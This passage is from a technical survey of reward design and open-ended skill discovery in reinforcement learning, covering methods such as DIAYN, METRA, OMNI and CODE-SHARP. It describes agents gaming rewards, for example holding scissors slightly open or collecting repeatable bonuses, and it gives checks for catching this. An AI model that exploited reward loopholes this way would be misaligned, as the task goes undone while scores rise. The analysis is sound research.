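In another task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors. The model wrote a reward for the scissors being open, and the agent collected it at each step by holding them slightly open, without finishing the task. The reward rose sharply while the success rate stayed low.

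Yang and colleagues describe both as terms with no valid causal link to the goal. That description fits the pot better than the scissors. The scissors task depends on how far the scissors are open, but the agent keeps getting rewarded for a small opening. This looks more like reward flooding than an irrelevant term.

The percentages cover all the rewards generated, not just those that Eureka or URDP would choose. Both methods compare rewards by task success, so they would normally discard one that the agent had gamed. A method that writes its own success conditions lacks this safeguard. Eureka's 10.4% is close to the hypothetical fault rate used earlier for a large skill archive.

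To repair these rewards, Yang and colleagues trained policies on many combinations of reward terms and weights. They used the results to build a graph showing which terms affected success and through which other variables. A language model then used the graph to write rewards for new tasks, giving a weight of zero to any term with no path to success in the graph.

On six tasks that had not contributed to the graph, the average success rate was 85% without any rounds of revision. The average fell to 9% when a language model produced the graph from only the task description and the list of observations. Apparently the model could not identify which terms would matter without evidence from training.

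Collecting that evidence took 4,200 training runs, or about 50 hours on eight high-end GPUs. Eureka used four extra rounds of 16 rewards on each new task, so the graph saves about 64 runs per task and would make up for the initial 4,200 after roughly 66 tasks. The graph covers only the variables used to build it, so a task that depends on how a soft object bends, for example, would need more training data.

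Yang and colleagues also tested rewards on recorded behaviour. People steered a real robot through 25 successful and 25 failed attempts at each of three tasks, and the researchers compared every success with every failure. Rewards the model wrote without the graph gave the successful attempt a higher average reward per step in 53.9% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Rewards written with the graph did so in 96.5% of pairs.

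Every reward passed the screening test in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. The test's bad examples came from a robot acting at random, which made it easier than a test that uses failed attempts by people trying to do the task. Those attempts are probably much closer to success, which makes them harder for a reward to rank correctly.

### Rewards that suit only part of training

A reward may also help a weak agent and hold back a stronger one, or the reverse. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) copies a partly trained policy several times, trains each copy briefly on a different reward and compares their success. In a task where a robot arm had to open a cabinet, comparisons made while the policy was still weak were unstable or favoured a dense reward, but later ones consistently favoured a different reward.

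The sign of trouble here is that success rises and then collapses. Agents trained throughout on a reward close to the true task reached a peak success score of 0.215 but finished at 0.022. Starting with the dense reward and then switching raised the peak to 0.389 and the final score to 0.163. This was a clear improvement on average over eight runs, but the agents still lost more than half of their peak performance.

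Wu and colleagues found no switching time that worked best for every set of rewards. Their method also needs at least one reward the agent can learn from. On a cube-stacking task, every version failed, so comparing the rewards revealed nothing.

### High scores with unintended behaviour

A policy can score well on the benchmark and still behave in a way nobody intended. For *A Bird's-Eye View*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips from 22 simulated robot tasks without knowing which method had produced each clip. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected someone to do the task.

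Raters evaluated 67 humanoid policies. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward for walking or crawling, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of these robots flailed their limbs instead of walking or crawling as a person would.

To check whether this was just a quirk of training, the researchers programmed two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward. The fault therefore lies in the reference reward, which combines terms for posture, forward speed and low effort. A reward written by a language model could agree with it perfectly and still have the same fault.

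Unnatural movement such as flailing might be acceptable in a simulation where the only goal is to cover ground, but it is harder to excuse in a task where a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy for that task scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A separate measure in the same benchmark, based on human preferences, scored that behaviour poorly.

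No method in the comparison achieved both consistent success and natural behaviour on the humanoid and assistive tasks. Adding the missing requirement to the reward or the feedback might help, but someone has to notice that it is missing first. In a separate study, for example, RoboForge's reference motions raised people's ratings.

### What a video does not show

People can find such problems by watching the policy act, but how well this works depends on whether success is visible. The table compares the raters' judgements of task completion with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

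| Benchmark | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (tabletop tasks) | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo (classic control) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (assisting a person) | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

In Meta-World, a viewer can usually see whether the robot has pressed the button or opened the drawer. In Assistax, the arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. Viewers therefore tended to overestimate how well the arm had done.

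On HumanoidBench, the raters scored the behaviour lower than the benchmark did. Forward speed is hard to judge when a robot moves strangely, and the raters also did not see much of the rewarded behaviour as walking or crawling. The low correlation is therefore evidence against the reference reward as well as against human judgement. Most of the ratings were also very low, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation.

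Vision-language models have the same difficulty with invisible quantities and may add their own errors. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with 0.23 for the human raters. This is a serious weakness in a search that uses such a model as its judge, because later rounds increasingly have to distinguish good policies from very good ones. The model also scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which people discovered only by inspecting the videos.

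The correlations in this small study are rough. Both raters belonged to the research team and knew the study's purpose, and only 24 clips have ratings from both. The uncertainty range for the Assistax correlation is 0 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. The scripted hopping and rocking are stronger evidence because they show directly that the reference rewards can be high without the intended behaviour.

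### Checking a reward and its policy

Someone with a generated reward and a trained policy can start with checks that need no further training. The order of the checks matters because an error in an early one can make later results misleading.

1. Check the success measure by hand on a few recorded episodes. For LavaGap, a task about reaching a goal without stepping in lava, Wang and colleagues' main results table gives 88.8% success with revised rewards. After they corrected how they counted successes, the figure was 54.4%, below the 64.4% that agents reached without shaping.

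2. Read the reward code alongside the interface documentation. Confirm that every field exists and that every action number means what the code assumes. For any bonus the agent can collect at every step, divide its size by (1 − γ) and compare the result with the reward for finishing.

3. Score recorded attempts with the reward before training on it again. The failures should include near misses and likely tricks, such as standing still or holding the scissors slightly open. Compare total reward as well as the average per step. Suppose holding a key pays 0.02 per step and reaching the goal pays 1. An agent that finishes in 20 steps and holds the key for ten of them gets 1.2 in total, or 0.06 per step. One that holds the key for 500 steps gets only 0.02 per step but a total of 10. The average favours the successful agent, while the total favours the one that never finishes. Discounting at 0.99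 shrinks the gap between the totals but does not reverse it.

4. Plot success, total reward and each reward component over training. If reward rises while success stays flat, look for repeated bonuses. If both stay near zero, check for misread fields, then see whether any other reward lets the agent learn the task. If success rises and then falls, compare the final policy with earlier saved versions.

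5. Measure what a video might hide, such as contact force, speed and direction of movement. Then have a person watch the policy from an angle that shows the outcome, even if an automatic judge has given it a high score.

6. Train several new policies on the same reward, and compare them with policies trained on other rewards. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the choice of reward explained an estimated 96% of the variation in results on DoorKey, but only 7% for the hopping robot. The second estimate is very uncertain, but a single bad result there could easily be bad luck in training. If the reward still looks sound, train for longer or with a stronger algorithm, because a more capable agent may find a loophole that the first one missed.

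## Deciding which skills to reward

All of these checks start from a task that somebody has already chosen. A method for open-ended skill discovery also has to choose the tasks. Researchers have tried two main approaches, first using a formula that rewards the agent for behaviours an observer can tell apart, and more recently asking a foundation model what would be worth learning.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

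*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the best-known method of the older kind. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random number z, say from 1 to 4, and the policy receives it as an extra input until the episode ends. At first, no number is tied to a particular behaviour. A second network, the discriminator, estimates z from each state the agent visits. The agent gets more reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to the correct number, so training pushes the four behaviours towards recognisably different states.

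In formal terms, DIAYN maximises the *mutual information* between the state S and the skill number Z:

I(S;Z) = E[log (p(s,z) / (p(s)p(z)))]

The fraction compares how often a state and a skill occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Since p(s,z) = p(s)p(z|s), the p(s) cancels, which leaves

I(S;Z) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)] = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. DIAYN keeps H(Z) as high as possible by drawing every skill equally often. An earlier method, VIC, learned how often to draw each skill and soon drew only a handful.

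Nobody knows the true p(z|s), so the discriminator's estimate q(z|s) takes its place. On average, no estimate can get a higher log-probability than the true distribution, so the substitution may understate the mutual information but never overstates it. The reward at each step is then

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25, and the natural logarithm gives these rewards:

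| Probability the discriminator gives the right skill | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.61 |
| 0.25 (a blind guess) | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.39 |

DIAYN also gives each skill a small reward for acting randomly. On a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, it produced skills for running forwards and backwards at various speeds, flipping, and falling over. Some of its skills solved two simple control benchmarks without ever receiving the benchmarks' rewards.

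The reward can't exceed log 4, or 1.39, and an agent can reach this ceiling without doing much. Suppose an agent in Craftax learns four skills, each of which moves it one square in a different direction and keeps it there. The discriminator soon identifies each skill with near certainty, so each earns about 1.39 per step. Four skills for making four different tools would earn no more, and they would earn less at first if their early steps looked alike.

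Eysenbach and colleagues knew that a slight difference in states is enough to make skills distinguishable, which is partly why they reward random actions. A skill that acts randomly wanders through different states, so the discriminator would confuse it with nearby skills unless the skills stayed far apart. In a simple grid world, the best solution divides all the squares evenly among the skills. But this still rewards covering more states, without giving special weight to anything a person might want done. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) found DIAYN unsuitable for a navigation task because too many distinct states had nothing to do with the goal.

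Better training would not fully solve this. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) presents a five-state environment in which one opening action reveals a hidden fact about how the environment works, and proves that every optimal set of DIAYN skills takes that action at most half the time.

Rewards for surprise can fail more completely. In another of their examples, the agent can either find out at the start whether an alarm will ever ring or keep a display of random digits running. Two standard rewards for unpredictable observations favour the display at every discount factor. The display is like the screen of static in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, but here the result is a theorem.

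### Paying for distance

Mutual information depends on whether two skills lead to different states, regardless of how far apart those states are. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) blame this for the simple, static behaviours that methods based on mutual information often produce. Their method, *METRA*, measures how far apart the skills take the agent, counting distance as the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another. This distance still makes sense when the agent sees only camera images.

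A network φ gives each state a position in a small space, often with just two dimensions. Training keeps the positions of states that are one step apart within a distance of 1. A skill z is now a direction in this space, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

This reward is the distance the step covers in direction z. Suppose z is (1, 0) and the agent starts at (0, 0). If it stops after one step, it earns at most 1 in total. If it ends at (40, 5), which takes at least 41 steps, it earns 40.

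Ignoring discounting, an agent gets no net reward from METRA for returning to where it started, as with potential-based shaping. But METRA's total reward still depends on where the agent ends up, so the agent gets more by finishing far from its starting point.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated environments. Only METRA found varied ways to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid using camera images alone. Methods that reward novelty struggled with some of the robots, which can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without going anywhere. METRA also lets the user request a skill that reaches a particular state, by setting z to point from the agent's current position towards that state's position.

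One weakness of METRA is that its distances between positions are the same in both directions. If falling off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes a hundred, METRA has to place the top and the bottom within 1 of each other. The tests also covered only movement and object handling, where distance is a fairly good guide to usefulness.

### Reward functions trained in sequence

DIAYN and METRA fix the number of skills, or the size of the skill space, before training starts. Meier and Mujika (2022), in *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, let the list grow. Their reward function is itself a neural network R, which takes an observation and returns a number. Each round trains a new version that pays for states just beyond the agent's current reach:

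1. The current policy runs for a while, and the program stores the states it visits as negative examples.
2. The agent then acts randomly for a fixed number of steps, and the states it stumbles into become positive examples.
3. The reward network learns to output a for the positive examples and −a for the negative ones, including the negative examples from all earlier rounds.
4. A new policy trains on this reward, with negative values replaced by zero.

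The loss in the third step is the sum of three averages: (R + a)² over the new negative examples, (R + a)² over all the stored ones, and (R − a)² over the positive ones.

Meier and Mujika tested this on a 32-by-32 maze with a danger zone where a wrong move sends the agent back to the start. An agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes on average to reach the far corner. The learned skills reached it after roughly 40 rounds.

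The later rewards were too hard to learn from scratch, so each new policy started with the previous policy's estimates of future reward and its learned features. The previous policy also controlled the first few steps of each episode. When the researchers removed any one of these aids, the agent failed after solving an average of 19 to 29 reward functions.

This method comes close to the open-ended loop of proposing a skill, learning it and building on it, without a person writing any rewards. But the rewards have no names or success conditions, so someone has to watch a policy to find out what it has learned. The method also doesn't distinguish useful skills from strange ones. The skills it learned on the half-cheetah included front flips, which Meier and Mujika count as an achievement.

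### The cheetah that rolled

Flips might be undesirable on a real robot. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) observed that a cheetah robot trained with METRA learned to roll in all directions, because METRA rewards getting far away regardless of how the robot travels. When the robot learned from camera images, it flipped over in more than 70% of episodes.

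Their method, FoG, multiplies METRA's reward by a score f for the state the agent moves into:

r = f(s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

The score is 1 for desirable states and a smaller number, 0 in the main experiments, for undesirable ones. When the state is a list of numbers, ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring function f as code. For the cheetah, the model correctly chose the angle of the robot's front and set the limit at 1.57 radians (90 degrees). When the state is an image, the image-and-text model CLIP checks whether the image looks more like "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over".

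The cheetah trained with FoG flipped far less than the one trained with METRA and covered about as much ground. Agents needed the diversity reward, since those trained on the foundation model's score alone learned nothing useful. A hand-written combination of rewards for running and not flipping left the cheetah almost motionless. On another task, where the robot had to stay out of one area, a simple hand-written score worked best. Each result comes from only three training runs.

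As written, the formula seems to open a loophole that METRA doesn't have. A score of 0 cancels losses as well as gains, so a robot could run forwards upright, roll back without losing reward, and then collect the same reward again. The low rate of flipping suggests that FoG's agents did not learn to do this, but a stronger agent might.

FoG also relies on a person to say what is undesirable. The foundation model turns that description into a score, and the diversity reward still generates the skills. The methods that follow have the foundation model suggest the skills.

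### ELLM: rewards for following suggestions

*Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) tests a method called ELLM on a modified version of Crafter. At each step, a captioning program describes the agent's surroundings. A language model receives this description, a list of possible verbs and the question "What do you do?", and answers with several goals, such as chopping a tree.

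After the agent acts, the captioner describes what happened. Another language model turns the caption and each goal into lists of numbers, which the program uses to measure how similar the caption is to each goal. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent earns a reward equal to that similarity. Goals the agent has already achieved in the episode no longer count, so it can't collect the same reward repeatedly.

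ELLM's agents unlocked about six Crafter achievements per episode during training, although they never saw the list of achievements. Agents rewarded for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and agents rewarded directly for the achievements unlocked nine.

About 65% of the suggestions were sensible and possible in the agent's situation. Another 14% did not fit the situation, 16% defied common sense, and 5% were reasonable but not allowed by the game. Among the goals that earned reward, the share that defied common sense was higher, at 32%.

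In ELLM, no one writes a success test for each goal, but a person has to supply the captioner, which determines what the agent can earn reward for. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. It often reported achievements that had not happened, though the agents still did fairly well.

A more basic problem was that the language model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe. The agent might make one by accident but would get no reward for it, and all the better tools require one. ELLM's prompt did not include what the agent had achieved in earlier episodes, so the model could not detect the omission.

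### LMA3: goals invented from experience

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, based goals on what the agent had already done. Their method, LMA3, works in a text-only kitchen where the agent can pick up, cut and cook ingredients. ChatGPT does three jobs:

- It reads the record of each episode and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, whether or not the agent was trying to.
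- It invents a harder goal and breaks it into two to four steps that the agent has already mastered.
- It reads the record again and judges which goals the agent achieved, which provides the reward.

After 10,000 episodes, the agent had collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, including "waste food" and "put a yellow ingredient in the kitchen cupboard". This count overstates the number of skills because it includes "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" separately. For a firmer test, the researchers wrote 69 goals of their own and used reliable code to search the agent's stored behaviour for them. They found successful examples of about 98% of these goals.

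ChatGPT therefore both writes the goals and judges success. The researchers checked its judgements on 100 episodes, 56 real successes and 44 failures, and it got 9% of each group wrong. With that mix, about 7% of the episodes it accepts as successes would be failures.

LMA3 uses no hand-written rewards, but its environment makes this easier. Everything the agent sees and does is already text, and the kitchen is identical in every episode. Each "skill" is a stored sequence of actions, so it would probably fail if the knife were in a different place. The prompts also include examples written by people, and replacing 11 simple examples with more imaginative ones made the agent's goals clearly more varied and abstract.

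### Learning progress

ELLM and LMA3 have no measure of which goals would teach the agent most at the moment. A common measure is *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, compute it from two running averages. Each time the program tests the agent, it updates

p_recent ← (1 − β) × p_recent + β × latest success rate

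p_gradual ← (1 − β) × p_gradual + β × p_recent

where β sets how quickly the averages respond. Because p_gradual lags behind, the gap between the two shows whether performance is changing:

learning progress = |p_recent − p_gradual|

If the agent's recent average is 0.30 and its gradual average is 0.20, learning progress is 0.10. Learning progress is zero for tasks the agent always fails and for tasks it always completes. Because learning progress is the absolute difference between the two averages, a task the agent is forgetting also scores highly and gets more practice. OMNI's full version corrects for successes that come from random actions and gives more weight to changes at low success rates.

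An agent's improvement at a skill can be measured once, as a learnability test for admitting the skill to the archive, or continuously, as learning progress for choosing what to practise next.

The trouble is that an agent can make steady progress on pointless tasks, such as endlessly rearranging the cutlery in a kitchen.

### OMNI: learnable and interesting

OMNI adds a language model to judge whether a task is interesting, meaning roughly that it is worthwhile and different enough from what the agent can already do. OMNI first weights every task by the agent's learning progress on it, then multiplies the weight by 0.001 if the model labels the task boring.

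Zhang and colleagues tested this on Crafter without the survival elements. They used 15 of the game's own achievements as the interesting tasks. To these they added 90 boring variations, such as collecting more of the same item, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. In the table, a task counts as learned if the agent completes it at least 20% of the time.

| How the program chose tasks | Learned, out of 105 possible tasks | Learned, out of 15 interesting tasks | Average success on interesting tasks |
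|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's agent even learned more of the boring tasks, presumably because progress on the main skills carried over to them.

This is good evidence that filtering out repetition helps, but it doesn't show that a language model can recognise a promising new skill. The researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the prompt included examples of how to choose. Later tests with other kinds of boring task, such as synonyms and combinations, gave similar results but had the same limitation. People also wrote the success tests for this experiment.

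In a second experiment, in the simulated kitchen AI2-THOR, GPT-4 generated the tasks and wrote the success tests. Each test is a sequence of conditions on objects that must become true in order. OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks to a success rate above 60%, while an agent whose tasks were randomly generated and selected by learning progress learned two. The comparison is weak because the random tasks could require up to ten conditions in a row, so most were probably far too hard.

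A test may not check everything its name describes. In one published example, GPT-4 proposed "Slice the potato with the knife", and its code required the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced. Unless the simulator requires a knife for slicing, the agent could pass by looking at the knife and slicing the potato some other way.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well as the task

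OMNI's tasks all take place in an existing environment. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the environment too. One model receives a sample of similar tasks from the archive, both learned and failed, and describes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. Another turns the description into Python code that builds the scene, moves its parts, computes the reward and ends the episode. A further check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough.

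An agent then trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task in the archive. If the agent fails, the model can revise the code, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the scene. In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the check rejected one as uninteresting. A much longer, 200-round run produced a wide range of tasks, but no agents were trained, and success on every task was assumed.

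OMNI-EPIC separates the reward from the success test. For "run forward", the robot might earn reward for its speed at every step, while the test checks whether it has passed a certain point. Faldor and colleagues argue that this makes the test less vulnerable to reward hacking, because the agent never trains on it. This is true within a single training run, but a language model writes both pieces of code from the same description, so both can contain the same mistake. The test also decides which tasks enter the archive and which ones go back for revision, so the process can still favour tasks with tests that are too easy to pass.

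In a study with 50 participants, people's judgements matched the success test's results 72.7% of the time, so the archive may include a fair number of skills that a person would not accept.

The four methods differ most in who writes the success test and in how much of the world people have to prepare.

| Method | Source of the skills | Success test | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | Language model | Similarity between the goal and a caption | Captioner, list of verbs, similarity threshold |
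| LMA3 | Language model | Language model reads the episode | Text-only world, prompt examples |
| OMNI in Crafter | Researchers' list, filtered by a language model | Researchers' code | Task list, tests, prompt examples |
| OMNI in AI2-THOR | Language model | Language model's conditions on objects | Kitchen, list of object properties, simplified actions |
| OMNI-EPIC | Language model | Language model's Python code | Physics simulator, robot, three starting tasks |

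### Predicting progress and compiling skills

Measuring learning progress requires repeatedly testing the agent on every task, which takes a lot of compute when there are many tasks. MAGELLAN, a 2025 method, instead trains the agent to predict its progress, so experience with one goal can inform the estimates for similar goals.

Discovery also slows down if each new goal takes more steps than the last, because the agent needs longer and longer to learn it, even when the goals are well chosen. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by turning mastered sequences into single skills, a process called compiling. A language model picks subgoals that a smaller, faster policy can already achieve reliably, and the smaller policy carries them out.

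For a stone pickaxe, the language model might set wood, a table, a wooden pickaxe and then stone as subgoals. When the whole sequence works, the smaller policy trains on all of its actions, labelled with the final goal. Once the policy's estimated chance of success is high enough, the language model can set a stone pickaxe as a single subgoal on the way to iron. HERAKLES assumes that another method has already produced the goals and their rewards, so it could complement LMA3 or OMNI.

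Learning progress can also miss an agent that is about to succeed. In a StarCraft example from Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, a team won 0% of its matches, so its success rate showed no progress. A video showed that the team had gained a clear advantage and then lost it against a single remaining enemy. Their method shows such videos to a vision-language model, which selected the same task for more training, and the win rate rose to about 80%. But the model could select only from a fixed set of scenarios.

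### Is "interesting" just what people have already written about?

A language model learns what is interesting from human writing, so one objection to these methods is that they can discover only what people have already described, and that a truly open-ended system should go further.

The experiments give this some support. ELLM's missing pickaxe shows that a gap in the model's knowledge can keep the agent from learning a whole branch of skills. LMA3's goal generator kept proposing recipes with different ingredients, although Colas and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of things to do in a kitchen. The gain from better prompt examples also suggests that the model's default suggestions are fairly conventional.

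Faldor and colleagues reply that familiar environments would still be useful for training. That is fair, but in saying so they concede the objection. They also searched online for the environments OMNI-EPIC had written and found no copies. The search rules out copying, but a bridge with both gaps and moving segments can be new to the internet and still be an obvious combination of old ideas. Finally, they expect a growing archive to lead the model further from its training data, which is a hypothesis.

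Colas and colleagues argue that people get most of their goals from their culture, such as learning the piano or finishing college, and then combine and change them. An agent that learned in isolation would have no reason to arrive at goals that people care about. The results for DIAYN and METRA support this, since neither method has a cultural bias and both produced a lot of falling over and rolling.

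Some of the best evidence on this question comes from an experiment without any reinforcement learning. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put AI coding agents on a simulated island for 30 hours and told them to be curious, but gave them no task. Many of the agents' activities came straight from human culture, including bowling, basketball and laying out constellations in blocks. But some agents discovered an effective technique that the island's designers did not know was possible. Agents with this experience generally did better than newcomers on later tasks, such as building a tall tower.

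The agents mostly borrowed their ideas about what to try, but the island's physics determined the results. A method that feeds the results back to the model can therefore find things nobody has written about. This feedback does not guarantee wide exploration. One of the 13 agents in the main experiment never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making patterns on the ground.

Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the model's judgement with human feedback, mainly because they expect any fixed measure of interest to stop working once a system optimises against it. That might prevent a flood of tasks that only sound interesting, but it would tie discovery more closely to human taste. Du and colleagues suggest combining ELLM with a reward for novelty, which could lead the agent to a wooden pickaxe that the model never mentions. Colas and colleagues propose adding DIAYN for fine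 movements that are hard to describe.

How much the objection matters probably depends on the environment. People have written a lot about Minecraft, so a language model can already suggest most of what is worth trying in Craftax. A game in which lava healed the player would be a harder test. Du and colleagues use walking into lava as an example of a goal that common sense should rule out, and a model that rules this out might never suggest the most useful skill in that game.

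## Rewarding skills that build on earlier skills: the CODE-SHARP method

In Craftax, an agent without an iron pickaxe will learn nothing from trying to mine a diamond, even though the goal is sensible. ELLM rewarded its language model's suggestions one at a time and had no way to detect that the model had left out the wooden pickaxe. In CODE-SHARP, the language model must list the earlier skills that each new skill depends on. The method turns these dependencies into code that rewards the agent for every step towards the new skill.

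CODE-SHARP stands for Continuous Open-ended Discovery and Evolution of Skills as Hierarchical Reward Programs. Bornemann and colleagues released the first version of the paper in February 2026 and had revised it heavily by November.

### A skill as a short program

Each skill in the archive is a small Python program with a success condition and an ordered list of requirements. A requirement is a yes-or-no test on the state, paired with an earlier skill that can make it true. One published archive contains this entry for crafting a stone pickaxe:

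- Success condition: the player's pickaxe is at level 2 (stone) or higher.
- Requirement 1: at least one piece of wood. Earlier skill: MineWood.
- Requirement 2: at least one stone. Earlier skill: MineStone.
- Requirement 3: a crafting table nearby. Earlier skill: PlaceCraftingTable.

The entry doesn't mention a wooden pickaxe, although the agent needs one to mine stone. MineStone includes that requirement, so later skills don't have to repeat it.

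Bornemann and colleagues define a skill's complexity as one plus the complexities of all the skills it calls directly. FindTree has no requirements, so its complexity is 1. MineWood calls FindTree, so its complexity is 2. PlaceCraftingTable has a complexity of 3, CraftWoodPickaxe 6 and MineStone 8. The stone pickaxe has a complexity of 1 + 2 + 8 + 3 = 14. The iron pickaxe has a complexity of 48, although its program lists only five requirements.

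In XLand-MiniGrid, the rules for making an object can change from one episode to the next. The program template therefore allows one requirement for each case, written as

requirement holds = (this case does not apply) or (the sub-goal is met)

Only the case that applies in the current episode can fail, so the program calls the skill that suits the current rules.

### Choosing the active skill

During training the agent always has a target skill. At every step, the program works out which skill the agent should be practising at that moment, called the active skill. For a skill k and a state s, the rule is

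active(k, s) = k, if all of k's requirements hold in s

active(k, s) = active(p, s), otherwise

where p is the skill paired with the first requirement of k that fails. The policy receives the active skill as its input, and it earns a reward when the active skill's success condition comes true.

The table traces the rule for a stone pickaxe, starting from an empty inventory. A crafting table takes two pieces of wood and a wooden pickaxe takes one. The trace covers the case where the agent builds its first crafting table beside a tree and the stone is some way off.

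| Situation | Requirements that fail, in the order the program meets them | Active skill |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in inventory | wood, then a tree nearby | FindTree |
| Tree nearby | wood | MineWood |
| 1 wood | stone, then a pickaxe, then a table, then a second piece of wood | MineWood |
| 2 wood | stone, then a pickaxe, then a table | PlaceCraftingTable |
| Table nearby, no wood left | wood | MineWood |
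| Table nearby, 1 wood | stone, then a pickaxe | CraftWoodPickaxe |
| Wooden pickaxe, no wood | wood | MineWood |
| Wooden pickaxe, 1 wood | stone, then a stone block nearby | FindStone |
| Stone block nearby | stone | MineStone |
| 1 wood, 1 stone, no table nearby | a table, then a second piece of wood, then a tree nearby | FindTree |
| 1 wood, 1 stone, table nearby | none | CraftStonePickaxe |

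Between the last two rows, the agent mines more wood, builds a second table and mines one more piece of wood, unless it happens to pass the first table on the way. The rule uses only the current state and stores no plan. This wastes some effort, but it also lets the agent recover automatically if it loses or uses up something it needs.

When CraftStonePickaxe becomes active, the agent is already standing by a table with the materials in hand. It can complete the skill with one action, so a yes-or-no reward is enough to learn from.

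The prompt tells the language model to put lasting requirements, such as owning a tool, before positional ones, such as standing next to a table. Otherwise the agent would walk to the table, leave to fetch wood and have to walk back.

Details of the code can also create loopholes. In the archive, MineWood succeeds when the agent has at least one piece of wood. If the code applied this condition literally, an agent that had one piece and needed two could stand by the tree and earn a reward on every step, much like the agent that carried its key forever. The coding prompt avoids this by telling the model to compare resources with the previous step, so that only a newly mined piece counts.

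A similar loophole seems to remain. FindTree rewards the agent for coming near a tree, so an agent could step away and come back to collect the reward again. The published training loop has no rule against this. The agents' results suggest they didn't do this much, but potential-based shaping would have prevented it.

### From proposal to archive

Each round of discovery has four stages:

1. *Proposal.* The program picks a category, such as crafting, navigation or fighting, and the language model has to propose a skill in it. The model sees the environment's source code, the current archive with the agent's success rates, and earlier proposals that failed. Before proposing anything, it has to write out which capabilities depend on which. The program collects ten proposals per round.
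2. *Coding.* A second prompt has the model turn each proposal into Python and check that every skill it calls exists. The model may fix small errors and rejects proposals it can't fix.
3. *Judging.* A third prompt has the model select at most two of the candidates. The judge checks each one against the game's rules and may not repair anything.
4. *Learnability test.* The program copies the agent, trains the copy on the new skill for four or five short training periods, and adds the skill to the archive if the copy's success rate rises by at least 0.05. Skills that fail go on the list of failed proposals.

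The prompts rule out skills that are too small or too broad. Turning left once is too small because it adds nothing to the primitive action, and "pick up any object" is too broad because a later skill that needs wood can't rely on it. The judge is also supposed to prefer a harder skill once the agent performs all of its prerequisites reliably. It should accept a prerequisite that leaves the agent a few steps short of the right square, since the agent can learn to move the rest of the way.

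Requiring a rise in the success rate screens out both impossible and trivial skills. The test doesn't check whether the condition matches the skill's name, and an audit of the judge found that some faulty conditions got into the archive.

Anyone rebuilding the method needs to know how many attempts are used to measure the 0.05 rise in success rate. If the true rate stayed at 50%, comparing 100 attempts before training with 100 after would show a rise that large about a quarter of the time by chance. Craftax can run many copies of the game at once, so it is easy to collect more attempts.

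### Improving skills already in the archive

After some rounds of discovery, CODE-SHARP also begins to revise old skills, a step Bornemann and colleagues call mutation. In each round it picks one skill to revise, with probability proportional to 1 − ρ, where ρ is the agent's success rate on that skill. A skill with a 10% success rate is therefore 18 times as likely to be picked as one with a 95% success rate.

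The language model writes five variants, following one of four kinds of instruction. The instruction may be to add a helpful requirement or swap in a better earlier skill, to put the requirements in a better order, to remove one that distracts the agent, or to change a number. In the trace above, for example, raising the wood needed for PlaceCraftingTable from two pieces to three would leave one piece over, so the agent could craft its wooden pickaxe at once.

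The program tries each variant with the current agent and keeps it if the success rate is higher. The agent needs no further training for this, because a variant only changes the route through skills it has already practised. A variant is not allowed to change the success condition, because loosening that condition would be the easiest way to raise the success rate.

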